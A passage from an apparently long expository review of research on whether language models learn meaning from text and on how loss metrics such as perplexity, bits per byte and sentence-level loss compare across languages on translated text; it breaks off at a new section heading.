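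Bender and Koller asked whether a model can *learn* the link between words and things, while Mandelkern and Linzen ask whether the link *exists*, so their reply isn't a refutation. The link exists in Luke's case although he knows almost nothing, so by the same standard a very poor model could produce words that refer. In Putnam's best-known example, people on an imaginary Twin Earth use the word "water" for a liquid that looks and behaves like water but has a different chemical composition. Before anyone knows the chemistry, both planets could produce the same texts. A model trained on either planet's texts would then have the same loss and internal states, but its word "water" would refer to a different liquid depending on the planet. In this sense of meaning, a model's words can have a meaning that the model didn't learn and that we couldn't detect by measuring the model.

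### The argument from intentions

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, think the ants are the right comparison. They argue that words have a literal meaning on a particular occasion only if the speaker has certain intentions, that language models have no such intentions, and that their outputs therefore mean nothing.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye support the first premise with ambiguous words. Sita says "A bat is stuck in the window", believing she has seen the animal. Everyone else can see that the object is a piece of sports equipment, so they take her to be talking about that. Most people would still judge that what she said is false, which suggests that her intention fixed what "bat" meant. Hattiangadi and Schoubye then argue more generally that any string of sounds or letters could mean anything in some possible language, so a speaker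 must at least intend to use the words according to the conventions of a particular language. The intention needn't be conscious. It can consist in Sita's thought about the animal causing her to speak.

They also apply this to the Peano example. Kripke required people who pick up a name to intend to use it as the previous speaker did. Someone who hears "Napoleon" and gives the name to a pet aardvark is no longer referring to the emperor. Against conceptual role theory, they argue that a model may follow the logical rules for "and" perfectly without meaning *and*, because an electrical circuit can follow the same rules. The rules concern conjunction only if the things they join are already meaningful statements.

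Hattiangadi and Schoubye base their second premise on how models work. They note that a program first cuts text into tokens that often don't match meaningful units, and they say that a model encodes "bat" the same way whether it refers to the animal or the equipment. The encoding is the same only at the first step. As Millière and Buckner explain, a model starts with a generic list of numbers for each token and then revises it, layer by layer, to fit the surrounding words. The revised numbers for "bat" can therefore differ between a text about caves and a text about cricket. This difference doesn't amount to an intention, but Hattiangadi and Schoubye can't conclude that models lack intentions by claiming that there is no difference.

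They also propose a test in which a community speaks English*, a language with the same grammar as English but very different meanings, and its texts have the same statistics as English texts. A model trained on those texts would be identical to one trained on English, so they conclude that meaning has no influence on what a model produces. But the test, like the earlier recoding demonstration, holds the statistics of the texts fixed, and meaning could influence a model only through them. The same argument would show that the weather has no influence on people who learn about it from the newspaper, because they would believe the same things if the weather changed and the newspaper didn't.

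Millière and Buckner describe several other philosophers who reject the first premise. Koch argues that a model's design can replace the intention Kripke requires, because it makes the model continue earlier patterns of use. Pepp drops the requirement, since children and people who repeat a name mechanically seem to refer without such an intention. This may explain how models refer with existing names, but they also seem able to introduce new names for things they have created, which is hard to explain as repetition.

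Hattiangadi and Schoubye use "ersatz meaning" for the meaning that readers supply when they treat a chatbot's output as if a competent speaker had written it. They accept that chatbots are useful and that readers can gain knowledge this way. Ersatz meaning is enough for measurement. When researchers sort a model's answers into "eight" and "nine", they need to know how a reader of English would take each answer, and it makes no difference whether the model intended anything by it.

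### What assertions can teach

Mathematicians can make some of these disputes more precise if they first define meaning. The earliest such result grew out of an exception that Bender and Koller had allowed. Collections of code include tests, in which programmers assert that two expressions have the same value. A line such as "assert x == 3" is some evidence of what the code does. People also tend to write sentences they believe, so "This cat is the cat that Mary owns" is evidence that two descriptions fit the same animal.

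Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021), in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, asked how much a learner could get from unlimited evidence of this kind. Their learner can check whether any two expressions have the same value in any context it chooses. It succeeds if it can represent each expression so that a program can use the representations to determine which expressions are equal in each context.

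If every expression has the same value wherever it occurs, the learner can succeed with a simple procedure. It goes through all possible strings in a fixed order, checks whether each one equals the given expression, and stops at the first match. The position of that match is the expression's representation. The procedure stops at the same string for "2+2" and "4", so they get the same representation. It identifies which expressions are equivalent but not what they refer to, and equivalence is the only aspect of meaning that the proof covers.

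When values can depend on context, the learner may fail. Merrill and colleagues construct a family of languages whose programs check whether a number n is less than a hidden constant M, which may be any whole number or infinity. Suppose the learner has tried a thousand values of n, and all of them were less than M. M could be infinite or slightly larger than any number the learner tried. Both possibilities remain after any finite number of such results, so no procedure can work for every language in the family.

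The result counts a learner as a failure unless it is right in every case. A learner that has checked every n up to a trillion would fail, even though it would be right about every program anyone is likely to run. Natural languages have expressions whose value depends on context, such as pronouns, and Merrill and colleagues expect these languages to be harder than code, if anything. But they don't claim to have proved anything about English, where a word's reference also depends on circumstances outside the text.

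### Reading entailment from probabilities

The next result was positive. Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022) proved in *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model* that, under certain assumptions, one can work out which sentences entail which from the probabilities of texts alone. One sentence *entails* another if the second is true in every situation in which the first is true. Carnap and Bar-Hillel used the same relation to compare the contents of sentences.

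The simplest version assumes speakers who choose at random among the sentences they believe. Suppose John has no cats, one cat or two cats, with equal probability, and the speaker knows which. The language has three sentences: "John has no cats", "John has at least one cat" and "John has at least two cats". If John has two cats, the speaker says each of the last two half the time. If John has one, only "at least one" is available. These are the probabilities of some two-sentence texts:

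| First sentence | Second sentence | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| At least two | At least one | 1/12 |
| At least two | At least two | 1/12 |
| At least one | At least two | 1/12 |
| At least one | At least one | 5/12 |

After "at least two", the speaker is just as likely to say "at least one" as to repeat "at least two", but after "at least one", the speaker is much less likely to say "at least two" than to repeat "at least one". Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen proved that, with such speakers, x entails y exactly when the text "x y" is as probable as "x x". A model that had learned the probabilities perfectly would therefore contain the entailments too, without any contact with the things the sentences describe.

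Nobody talks like this, so they also considered speakers who try to be informative and brief. In this version, a text becomes more probable the more it tells the listener and less probable the more effort it costs. If x entails y, then y adds nothing for a listener who has already taken in x. The choice between adding y and stopping then depends only on the effort of saying y. The same holds if the speaker says y and considers repeating it. So x entails y exactly when two ratios are equal:

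p(x, then y) / p(x, then stop) = p(y, then y) / p(y, then stop)

The proof requires exact probabilities, which are hard to get. Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen estimated that finding the probabilities of four-word sentences well enough by counting would take a collection of about 10¹⁰ sentences, roughly the size of the training data for the 2020 model GPT-3. Ten-word sentences would take about 10¹⁷, or ten million times as many. A language model can estimate the probability of a sentence that isn't in its training data, but in 2022 the researchers doubted that these estimates were accurate enough.

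### The test came out backwards

In *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?*, Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024) tried the test on real models, including GPT-2 and several versions of Llama. Their score was the difference between the logarithms of the two ratios. According to the theory, the score should be near zero for entailment and higher otherwise, because informative speakers rarely add what they have already implied. Someone who has said "I have two cats" might continue with "One is orange", but would rarely add "I have a cat".

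The score separated entailed from non-entailed sentences well above chance on four standard collections of sentence pairs, but in the opposite direction from the theory's prediction, with higher scores for entailed sentences. The reversal remained when contradictions were left out. Models that predicted text better generally gave a clearer separation, and in one model tracked during training, the separation improved sharply at around a billion tokens. However, the score did go in the predicted direction for specially constructed pairs that depended on "and" and "or", and mostly did for pairs that depended on numbers.

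Merrill and colleagues suspected that the assumption about speakers was at fault. To check, they took runs of six consecutive sentences from books, news, reviews and other sources, and looked for cases in which the first five entailed the sixth. They kept the cases on which two automatic classifiers agreed, then removed mistakes by hand. The share of runs with an entailed sixth sentence ranged from 0.24% on Wikipedia to 1.88% in one collection of news. By a conservative calculation, speakers who avoid redundancy would produce an entailed sentence at most about once in 22,000 times, so the real rates are roughly 50 to 400 times higher.

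People repeat themselves for good reasons, such as to explain something. After "All trains are cancelled today", a helpful writer may add "So the 8:15 isn't running", which follows from the first sentence but saves the reader from having to work it out. Merrill and colleagues sketch how a theory that accounted for explanations might predict the reversed score. The 2022 theorem still holds for the speakers it describes, but real writers differ from them, so we can't use it to predict how entailment affects ordinary text.

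The experiment suggests only that models trained to predict words pick up on some effects of entailment, which is a relation between sentences and wouldn't help the octopus find a coconut. Even this conclusion needs some caution, because an entailed sentence often reuses words from the sentence before it, and that alone could raise its probability. Merrill and colleagues' comparison with a test based on sentence length doesn't rule out this explanation.

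### What a speaker had in mind

Bender and Koller's own definition of meaning, a speaker's intent, is the subject of a theorem by Cheng and Cotterell (2026), in *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language from Textual Corpora*. They treat the intended meaning M, the utterance U and the context C as random quantities. The context is everything apart from the current utterance, including who is speaking and what they said before. The uncertainty about the meaning that remains after reading the utterance has two parts:

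H(M | U) = H(M | U, C) + I(M; C | U)

The first part is ambiguity that remains even for someone who knows the context. Cheng and Cotterell assume that it is usually small, because people generally understand each other. The second part is what the context would reveal and the utterance doesn't. If there are k possible meanings, the probability P of recovering the right one from the utterance alone has an upper limit:

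P ≤ 1 − [H(M | U) − H₂(P)] / log₂(k − 1)

H₂(P) is the entropy of a yes-or-no outcome with probability P. Suppose people say "It's cold in here" equally often to get someone to close a window, turn up the heating, or fetch a coat, or just to make conversation. The sentence alone leaves four equally likely meanings, which is 2 bits of uncertainty, so the formula limits P to 1/4, the same as a random guess. A person in the room might know at once that the speaker means the window, in which case both bits belong to the second part.

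The limit applies to any way of representing the utterance, including the internal states of a perfect model trained on unlimited text. Cheng and Cotterell prove a similar limit for meanings on a continuous scale, such as shades of colour, where success means coming close enough. Their tests on artificial languages, Mandarin sentences that leave out a pronoun, and descriptions of colours supported the theory.

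The theorem is correct, but it applies to people as well as models. Someone who finds a scrap of paper with "It's cold in here" on it faces the same limit, even if they know English perfectly and have been cold. The severity of the limit also depends on what counts as context. A model usually receives the preceding text along with the sentence, and if that text mentions a draught from the window, much of the uncertainty disappears. The rest depends on information that nobody wrote down. The theorem therefore gives a reason why text can't reveal everything speakers intend, but it doesn't show that text reveals nothing of what their sentences conventionally mean.

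### Learning to use "let alone"

If models learn some meaning while predicting words, researchers should be able to find out when. Scivetti, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Learn Constructional Semantics, Not To Mention Syntax*, studied four rare English expressions: "let alone", "much less", "not to mention" and "never mind". "I couldn't lift a tiny rock, let alone a huge one" implies that tiny rocks are easier to lift than huge ones. "Let alone" occurs only a few thousand times per billion tokens in the training texts they checked.

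A model might assign a high probability to "Lifting a tiny rock is easier than lifting a huge one" simply because it is true. To separate the effect of "let alone" from general knowledge, Scivetti and colleagues measured how much more surprising the false version ("harder") was than the true one. They then replaced "let alone" with "or", which implies no such comparison, and measured again. If the false version is 5 bits more surprising after "let alone" but only 3 bits more surprising after "or", the model gets that item right, because "let alone" has increased the true version's advantage beyond what general knowledge gives it. Other items reversed the rocks, as in "I couldn't lift a huge rock, let alone a tiny one", so that the expression contradicted common sense. The test used about 3,500 pairs of sentences for each expression.

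To test form, they checked whether a model had learned where the expressions can occur. For example, "I couldn't lift a tiny rock, or I couldn't lift a huge one" is grammatical, but replacing "or" with "let alone" makes it ungrammatical.

Scivetti and colleagues tested 36 models. Several with fewer than 400 million parameters, which is small by current standards, were sensitive to both the form and the meaning of the expressions. Models trained on about as much text as a child encounters did no better than chance on meaning. The models they could follow through training learned form first. Scores on form levelled off early, as scores on general grammar tests do, while scores on meaning rose much later, more like scores on a test of world knowledge. Early in training, the models often chose whatever was typically true and ignored the expression.

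This is good evidence that lowering the loss can teach a model part of how an expression affects what follows from a sentence. It also shows that a model can use an expression correctly long before it learns this effect. The researchers measured this directly from the probabilities of whole sentences or words, so the result doesn't depend on a model's ability to follow instructions.

The distinction between form and use also appears with much more common words. In *Measuring Form and Function in Language Models*, Vázquez Martínez and Yang (2026) compared how 45 models and two- and three-year-old children choose between "the" and "a". Using recordings of twelve children with their mothers, they removed the article from what the child said and had each model choose one. One benchmark, for form, measured whether the articles combine freely with different nouns. The other, for function in conversation,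 measured how often a speaker changes the article the other person just used with the same noun. A child whose mother says "I'll make you a gate" can answer "Found a gate", but "Found the gate" would suggest a particular gate that they both had in mind.

The children met both benchmarks after hearing perhaps 10 to 20 million words. No model trained on a comparable amount of text met both, but two models trained on far more did. So models can learn this function from text, but they seem to need much more language than children, who also have the gate in front of them.

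### What translations share inside a model

Acevedo, Mascaretti and colleagues (2025), in *An approach to identify the most semantically informative deep representations*, treated meaning as what a sentence shares with its translations, which is the most useful sense for measurement. They gave models sentences from translated books, one language at a time and without instructions, and compared the models' internal states.

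For each English sentence, Acevedo and colleagues find the English sentence with the most similar internal state. They then take the Spanish translations of the two and count how many other Spanish sentences are closer to the first translation than the second is. The resulting score is 0 if the second is always the closest, and about 1 if the English states carry no information about the Spanish ones. When the researchers shuffled the translations so that sentences no longer matched, the score was 1 in every layer.

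With the correct pairs, the score was high in the first layers, where the states depend heavily on the language. In DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, the score fell to about 0.2 and stayed low between roughly 40% and 90% of the way through the model. It rose again in the last layers, which prepare output in a particular language. In the much smaller Llama3.1-8b, the lowest score was about 0.3, and the score was low over a narrower range of layers. These scores were calculated from the last 20 tokens of each sentence. With longer sentences and about 50 tokens, the score for DeepSeek-V3 fell to about 0.05.

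A score of 0.2 is far from a perfect match. In a sample of 2,000 sentences, it means that an English sentence's nearest neighbour ranks about 200th on average among the Spanish ones, compared with about 1,000th by chance. The score was lower for English and Spanish than for English and Italian, and higher still for Italian and Spanish, although those two are more closely related to each other than to English. For German and Hungarian it never fell below 0.5. Acevedo and colleagues suspect that the differences reflect how much training text the model had in each language. If so, a model's internal states for two sentences with the same meaning can differ because the model was trained on less text in one of the languages.

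Acevedo and colleagues conclude that what the two languages share inside the model must be meaning. Shared names and numbers could explain some of the similarity, but probably not all of it, because they are present from the first layers, which showed little similarity. A greater limitation is that the researchers compared internal states without changing them. Millière and Buckner hold that a state represents something only if the model also uses the information in it. Researchers can test this by altering the state and checking whether the output changes accordingly. Similar internal states therefore don't guarantee similar behaviour, and models sometimes give inconsistent answers to reworded versions of the same question.

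## Can a model's loss on translated text be compared across languages?

A model's internal states for a sentence and its translation can be similar while its losses on the two are very different. Developers use these losses to judge which languages a model has learned well, because many languages have no good sets of test questions. Comparing a model's losses on Turkish and English newspapers wouldn't show which language it has learned better, because the Turkish papers might cover less predictable subjects. Researchers therefore use *parallel text*, a set of sentences with their translations in one or more other languages.

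### The reasoning behind parallel text

In *Are All Languages Equally Hard to Language-Model?*, Cotterell, Mielke and colleagues (2018) trained and tested a separate model for each of 21 languages on European Parliament speeches, so that all the models would predict "approximately the same information". Ordinary collections of text would have differed in size and subject as well as in language.

Mielke, Cotterell and colleagues (2019), in *What Kind of Language Is Hard to Language-Model?*, used the word *intent* for the thought that a sentence and its translations share. They reasoned that if the German version of an intent has a higher surprisal than the English version, either the German contains more information or the German model predicted it less well. They suspected that poorer prediction accounted for much of the difference, since their models were far from perfect, and they hoped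 that diligent translators would keep any difference in information small.

Park, Steimel and colleagues (2020), in *Morphology Matters*, applied the same reasoning to 145 translations of the Bible in 92 languages. They took differences in surprisal per verse to reflect mainly the quality of the models, because translators intend each verse to have the same meaning in every language. *Do Chinese models speak Chinese languages?* (2025) relies on the same assumption. It compares models from Chinese and Western developers on parallel text "to ensure the same information content in each language".

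Here "information" means what a sentence says, whereas surprisal also counts the choice of words.

### Eight scores for one sentence

Researchers also disagree about what to divide the surprisal by. The sentence "The bridge is closed until Monday" has 33 characters, and its Russian translation, "Мост закрыт до понедельника", has 27. UTF-8, the usual way of storing text, uses one byte for an English letter or a space and two for a Russian letter, so the English takes up 33 bytes and the Russian 51. Suppose a model's tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, produces 6 tokens for the English and 12 for the Russian, and the total surprisals are 30 and 36 bits.

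| Score | Calculation | English | Russian | Better result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence-level loss | Total surprisal | 30 | 36 | English |
| Per-token loss | Total ÷ number of tokens | 5 | 3 | Russian |
| Perplexity | 2 to the power of the per-token loss | 32 | 8 | Russian |
| Bits per character | Total ÷ number of characters | 0.91 | 1.33 | English |
| Bits per byte | Total ÷ number of bytes | 0.91 | 0.71 | Russian |
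| Bits per English character | Total ÷ characters in the English version | 0.91 | 1.09 | English |
| Information parity | Total for the English version ÷ total | 1 | 0.83 | English |
| Mean reciprocal rank | Average of 1 ÷ rank of the correct token | 0.42 | 0.68 | Russian |

Lower is better for the first six scores, and higher is better for the last two. Mean reciprocal rank is the average of 1/r, where r is the correct token's position when the vocabulary is sorted from most to least probable. The table assumes that the correct English token came first once, second twice, fifth twice and tenth once, and that the correct Russian token came first six times, second four times and tenth twice. The score depends only on these positions, so it is the same whether the model gave its first choice a probability of 0.9 or 0.02.

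The result is a tie, with four scores for each language. A different tokenizer would change the result. If it cut the Russian sentence into 6 tokens instead of 12 and the model still gave the sentence the same probability, the total would stay at 36 bits, but the per-token loss would double to 6 bits and the perplexity would rise from 8 to 64, twice the English figure.

Spelling has a similar effect on bits per character. Czech has a single letter, č, for the sound that German writes as *tsch*. If the Czech word *puč* and its German equivalent *Putsch* have the same surprisal, the German word gets half as many bits per character because it has twice as many letters. Cotterell and colleagues therefore divided every language's total bits by the length of the English version. In their main experiment, French had about 0.78 bits per character and English 0.85, so French looked easier to predict.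 Dividing by the English length raised the French figure to 0.92, which made English look easier.

Bits per English character, information parity and sentence-level loss always rank the languages in the same order, because the length and surprisal of the English version are the same whichever language is compared with it. However, *Outgrowing the Curse of Multilinguality* (2025), a paper on adapting models to new languages, points out that information parity also rises when a model's English gets worse. In the example, if the English total rose from 30 to 36 bits, the parity for Russian would reach a perfect 1 without any improvement in Russian. The researchers avoided this by taking the English figure from a separate, fixed model. The problem also affects comparisons between different developers' models, since a model with excellent English gets a lower parity for Russian than a model with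 mediocre English and the same Russian loss.

### Six scores on United Nations and European Parliament text

Poelman and de Lhoneux (2026), in *Form and Meaning in Intrinsic Multilingual Evaluations*, checked how often such disagreements occur in practice. They trained small models on parallel text from the United Nations (6 languages) and the European Parliament (21 languages). For each collection, they trained one model per language and one model on all the languages together. They then used FLORES-200, a set of about 2,000 sentences in some 200 languages, to calculate all the scores in the table except bits per byte and sentence-level loss.

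The results for the separate United Nations models depended on the measure used. In bits per character, Chinese was far from the other languages, probably because it needs far fewer characters to express the same content. That gap was smaller in bits per English character and information parity, but on those measures French stood apart because its translations were long, even though its per-token loss was lower than English's. The order of Arabic, Chinese and English also changed during training on the loss-based measures, but not on mean reciprocal rank.

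Training one model on all the languages changed the ranking again. The languages written in the Latin alphabet now did best, whereas Russian had come second when each language had its own model. A non-Latin alphabet isn't always a handicap, though. The results for Bulgarian and Greek, the only two European Parliament languages in the experiment that don't use Latin letters, didn't stand out as the Chinese and Arabic ones had.

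Poelman and de Lhoneux conclude that scores on translated text aren't comparable across all languages. They trace the problem to Shannon's definition of information, which excludes meaning, so keeping the meaning constant doesn't cancel the effect of form. Poelman, Bauwens and de Lhoneux (2025), in *Confounding Factors in Relating Model Performance to Morphology*, had already argued that parallel texts are still different texts with different probability distributions, and that converting perplexity into another score doesn't change this. They accept comparisons on the same text in the same language. If the models have different tokenizers, researchers should first convert the results to a shared unit such as characters.

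The point about distributions is correct, but the French result doesn't depend on it. A long translation's total loss is divided by more tokens, so its per-token loss can be low even when its total is high. We can tell what remains of the problem only after removing such arithmetic effects.

### Fifty models and the effect of the units

Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Apples to Apples?*, tried to do this with 50 small GPT-2-style models. They trained five models in each of ten languages, with vocabularies of about 8,000 to 82,000 tokens. All the models learned from the same parallel text, mostly film and television subtitles, with about 20 million words per language.

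The models with the smallest vocabularies looked best on perplexity, per-token loss and mean reciprocal rank, whatever the language. A small vocabulary cuts a text into more tokens, which lowers the average surprisal per token. It also leaves fewer wrong tokens that could rank above the right one. Chinese always came last on bits per character and bits per byte. One Chinese version of the bridge notice, 这座桥关闭到星期一, has only 9 characters. Each takes three bytes, but the total of 27 is still less than the English version's 33. If the Chinese sentence also had a surprisal of 30 bits, it would have 3.3 bits per character and 1.1 per byte, compared with 0.91 on both measures for the English.

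Yang and colleagues measured these effects with rank correlations, which are 1 or −1 when two rankings are identical or exactly reversed and near 0 when they are unrelated:

| Score | Compared with the number of | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Bits per character | Characters | −0.81 |
| Bits per byte | Bytes | −0.94 |
| Perplexity | Tokens | −0.93 |
| Per-token loss | Tokens | −0.93 |
| Mean reciprocal rank | Tokens | 0.89 |
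| Sentence-level loss | Characters | −0.38 |
| Sentence-level loss | Bytes | 0.14 |
| Sentence-level loss | Tokens | −0.19 |

The first five correlations are statistically significant and the last three are not. The pattern was the same in six larger models trained on about twenty times as much text in Arabic, Chinese or English.

These results are a strong argument against ranking languages by perplexity or bits per byte, but weaker evidence that sentence-level loss is free of such effects. For characters and bytes, the researchers averaged the five models for each language, leaving ten data points. With so few, a rank correlation has to be about 0.65 in size to be significant at the 5% level, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate correlation between a language's loss and the length of its texts.

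The languages' rankings by sentence-level loss also varied more across test collections than their rankings by the other scores. Yang and colleagues consider this a strength, because the other scores are stable only to the extent that they reflect alphabets and tokenizers. That seems right, but it also means one test collection isn't enough to establish which language a model handles better.

### An English model that looks best at Russian

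The original GPT-2, which OpenAI trained on English text, makes the problem with perplexity easy to see. Yang and colleagues tested it on the FLORES sentences in four languages, and on choosing the grammatical sentence from a pair, where guessing gives a score of 0.5. The losses here are in bits, and the token counts follow from the total and per-token losses:

| Language | Tokens per sentence, roughly | Perplexity | Sentence-level loss | Grammar test |
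|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 25 | 49.8 | 143 | 0.97 |
| Chinese | 80 | 32.8 | 401 | 0.54 |
| Russian | 110 | 9.5 | 359 | 0.43 |
| Arabic | 100 | 12.2 | 362 | 0.50 |

GPT-2's per-token perplexity is about one-fifth as high on Russian as on English, although the model does slightly worse than chance on Russian grammar. Its tokenizer has few entries for Russian words, so it splits them into short pieces, sometimes only part of a letter. Predicting the next letter is easier than predicting the next word because there are only a few dozen letters to choose from. But a sentence takes many such predictions, and in total they require two and a half times as many bits as the same sentence in English.

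The same thing happens in multilingual models. English made up 31.3% of the training text of BLOOM, an openly available model, and Chinese made up 18.3%. There was little or no Russian. Yang and colleagues expected a good metric to rank the languages by their share of the training text. They tested two versions of BLOOM, with 1.1 and 7.1 billion parameters, on English, Chinese, Arabic and Russian. Russian ranked first by perplexity, and Chinese ranked last by both bits per character and bits per byte. Only sentence-level loss produced the expected order. They report the same pattern in seven other models, though for five they could check only whether the main training language ranked first.

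Models generally learn a language better from more text, and the difference between 31% and almost nothing is so large that a score that puts Russian first must be misleading. A language's share of the training text is a less reliable standard when the differences are smaller. *The Roots of Performance Disparity in Multilingual Language Models* (Shani, Reif and colleagues, 2026) describes how a language with little training text can benefit from related languages in the mix. It also points out that the same number of bytes holds different amounts of content in different languages. In the bridge example, the Russian takes up about one and a half times as many bytes as the English.

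Ranking losses by training share also assumes that the languages would have the same loss if a model had learned them equally well, which is part of what the test was meant to establish. Four languages can be ranked in only 24 ways, and the two BLOOM models were trained on the same mix of text, so they amount to little more than one test. The experiment therefore supports using sentence-level loss to find large gaps in what a model has learned, but not to rank languages with similar losses.

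### The case for counting bytes

Shani and colleagues conclude from a survey of earlier research that gaps between languages seldom come from the languages themselves. They blame tokenizers that break words in unhelpful places, encodings that use more bytes for some alphabets, and unequal amounts of training text. Because perplexity depends on the tokenizer, they consider scores per character, per byte or per morpheme (the smallest meaningful part of a word) more robust.

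This is a good argument when comparing models on the same text in one language. The Russian notice takes up 51 bytes however a tokenizer splits it, so the model with fewer bits per byte gave the notice a higher probability. Yang and colleagues also accept bits per byte for this purpose.

The argument fails across languages because the number of bytes also depends on a technical choice, the text encoding. Windows-1251, an older encoding for Russian, uses one byte per letter. If we counted bytes in that encoding, the Russian notice would have 1.33 bits per byte instead of 0.71. English would then have the lower score, even though the sentences and the model's probabilities hadn't changed. Shani and colleagues themselves warn that differences between encodings and writing systems distort such scores. Their broader claim, that much of the gap comes from design choices, doesn't depend on using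 bytes as the unit.

### What parallel text cancels

Sentence-level loss avoids these problems of arithmetic, but we still have to interpret it. If each sentence has exactly one meaning, the two identities from earlier sections combine into a sum of three terms, for meaning, wording and the model's divergence. Write L_A for the expected loss per sentence in language A, and D_A for the divergence of the model in that language:

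L_A = H(M) + H_A(X | M) + D_A

Parallel text has the same meanings in both languages, so H(M) disappears when we subtract the loss in language B:

L_A − L_B = [H_A(X | M) − H_B(X | M)] + [D_A − D_B]

The first bracket measures how much more choice of wording one language offers than the other, and using parallel text does not remove this difference. The second measures how much better the model has learned one language than the other.

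In the example of the five answers to when a film starts, the meaning had 0.72 bits of entropy and the wording had 1.29. If another language had only one way to say each time, a perfect model of that language would have an average loss of 0.72 bits, and a perfect model of English would have 2.01. The English model is no worse, and the English answers contain no more information about the film. Mielke and colleagues wrote that a higher surprisal means either more information or a worse prediction. That is true only if "information" includes the choice between "At eight" and "8 pm", which people don't mean when they say that translations contain the same information.

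Some comparisons avoid this difficulty. Suppose further training lowers a model's average loss on a fixed set of Russian sentences from 36 bits to 33, and on their English translations from 30 to 29. As with OpenAI's fixed set of code, the whole fall in loss is a fall in divergence, by 3 bits in Russian and 1 in English. Without assuming anything about how the two languages compare, we can conclude that the model improved by more bits in Russian, but we still can't tell which language it now models better.

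### Grammar that forces a choice

The derivation assumed that a sentence and its translation have exactly the same meaning, but grammar often prevents this. Russian has no articles, so a translator putting "Мост закрыт до понедельника" into English has to choose between "the bridge" and "a bridge". The Chinese version above begins with 这座桥, which means "this bridge". In Turkish, "Ali came" is usually *Ali geldi* if the speaker knows it first-hand and *Ali gelmiş* if the speaker heard it from someone else or inferred it. The English sentence doesn't include this information, so the translator has to add it by choosing a form. If both forms were equally likely, the choice would add one bit to the Turkish sentence.

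Cotterell and colleagues investigated how much of the difference in loss between languages comes from word endings. They counted the distinctions each language makes with its word forms, such as singular and plural, and found that languages with more distinctions tended to have higher losses (a correlation of 0.59). When they replaced every word with its dictionary form, so that "talked" became "talk", and retrained the models, the correlation disappeared. The loss for Finnish fell from 1.05 to 0.79 bits per English character, while the loss for English fell only from 0.85 to 0.83, which left Finnish slightly easier to predict than English.

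Cotterell and colleagues did not decide between two possible explanations. Endings may add information that a reader can't predict, as the Turkish ones do. Or they may be predictable in principle, but not by the models of the time. In "these books are heavy", for example, three words mark the plural, but after "these" a good model can predict that "books" and "are" will be plural.

Later results suggest that the models were responsible for at least part of the difference. With better models, Mielke and colleagues found that Finnish was much easier to predict and that the correlation with word forms had almost disappeared. When they used models that predict characters instead of pieces of words, German stayed the hardest language, but almost every other language changed its place in the ranking.

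Park and colleagues found a similar dependence on the tokenizer. With a standard tokenizer, the surprisal of a Bible verse correlated strongly (0.80) with the number of different words in that language's Bible. The correlation fell to 0.50 with a tokenizer designed to find meaningful parts of words, and to 0.19 when each character was a token. The verses were the same in all three cases. So a tokenizer can affect even sentence-level loss, which isn't divided by the number of tokens, because the tokenizer influences how well a model learns the language.

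These experiments can't show how large the difference would be between perfect models. Shani and colleagues cite research showing that people convey information at similar rates per second in different languages, because languages that pack more information into each word are spoken at fewer words per second. This doesn't settle how many bits a translated sentence contains. If a sentence takes longer to say in one language than in another, equal rates would mean that the longer version contains more bits.

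Richard Sproat and other researchers once proposed a more direct approach, a database of close translations in varied languages, with detailed grammatical labels that could be used to count what each language adds. According to Poelman and de Lhoneux, nobody seems to have fully completed it. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that sentence-level loss may reflect both how well a model has learned a language and how much information the language encodes. They recommend it as the "least biased option" among the usual scores, which is a weaker claim than saying it measures only the model's knowledge.

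### What translators change

Translators also add and remove things that grammar doesn't require. Mielke and colleagues list helpfulness, sloppiness, showing off and consideration for what readers already know as possible reasons. Someone translating a speech that mentions "Number 10" might write "the British prime minister's office", which makes the sentence longer and the reference clearer. Two careful translators can also word the same sentence differently. Experiments described later use several translations of one text to test how much this matters.

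Translations may also differ systematically from text originally written in the same language. Many linguists have argued that the language of translations, which they call *translationese*, is simpler. If so, parallel text would make some languages look easier than they are. Cotterell and colleagues warned that simplified wording may have lowered the loss for the other languages in their collection, since many of the speeches were originally in English, but English still had the lowest loss.

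Mielke and colleagues tested the idea directly. The records of the European Parliament show which language each speaker used, so the researchers could separate original German from translated German, and likewise for other languages. They couldn't simply compare the average surprisals of the two groups, because German speakers might prefer more complicated subjects. Instead they fitted a formula for the surprisal y of each sentence:

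y = n × eᵈ × random variation

Here n is the size of the intent, which is the same in all languages, and d is the difficulty of the language for the model. For example, if an intent has size 100, its translation would have a surprisal of about 100 bits in a language with difficulty 0 and about 111 bits in a language with difficulty 0.1. The method estimates all the sizes and difficulties together, even when some translations are missing. Original German and translated German count as two languages, each with its own difficulty.

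Original text at first seemed slightly harder to predict than translated text. Over the eight languages with enough original sentences, its difficulty was higher by 0.027 on average, or about 2.7% more bits. But the researchers had trained the models mostly on translations, which may have made translated text easier to predict. They therefore trained new models on equal amounts of original and translated text, balancing one of ten languages at a time. The difference was then −0.0044, less than half a percent in the opposite direction and well within the margin of error. Translated text was different from original text, but it was no easier to predict when the training data contained equal amounts of both.

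The result removes one objection to parallel text but raises another. Most models today are trained mainly on text that people wrote directly in each language. The FLORES sentences come from English-language sites such as Wikinews, so the English versions are originals and all the others are translations. If models are best at predicting the kind of text they were trained on, FLORES gives English an advantage. Mielke and colleagues' first result suggests an effect of a few percent, but their models were small and trained only on parliamentary speeches, so the figure could be quite different for a current model.

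## Do the conclusions change with the choice of translation or paraphrase?

Most parallel collections contain one translation of each sentence per language, although a translator could have worded almost any sentence differently. Poelman and colleagues illustrate the risk with a Spanish question about chess and two ways of putting it into English. Their perplexities are hypothetical, and the totals here assume that each word is one token:

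| Sentence | Perplexity | Total surprisal, in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Sabe jugar al ajedrez | 20 | 17.3 |
| Do you know how to play chess | 22 | 31.2 |
| Can you play chess | 18 | 16.7 |

The Spanish model looks better than the English one if the test set contains the longer English version, but worse if it contains the shorter one. The ranking also reverses when loss is totaled over each sentence, and the gap between the two English versions is even larger because one has seven words and the other has four.

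A real test set has hundreds or thousands of sentences, so such reversals might cancel out. Two research groups tested this on the same German translations and reached different conclusions.

### Four German versions of the news

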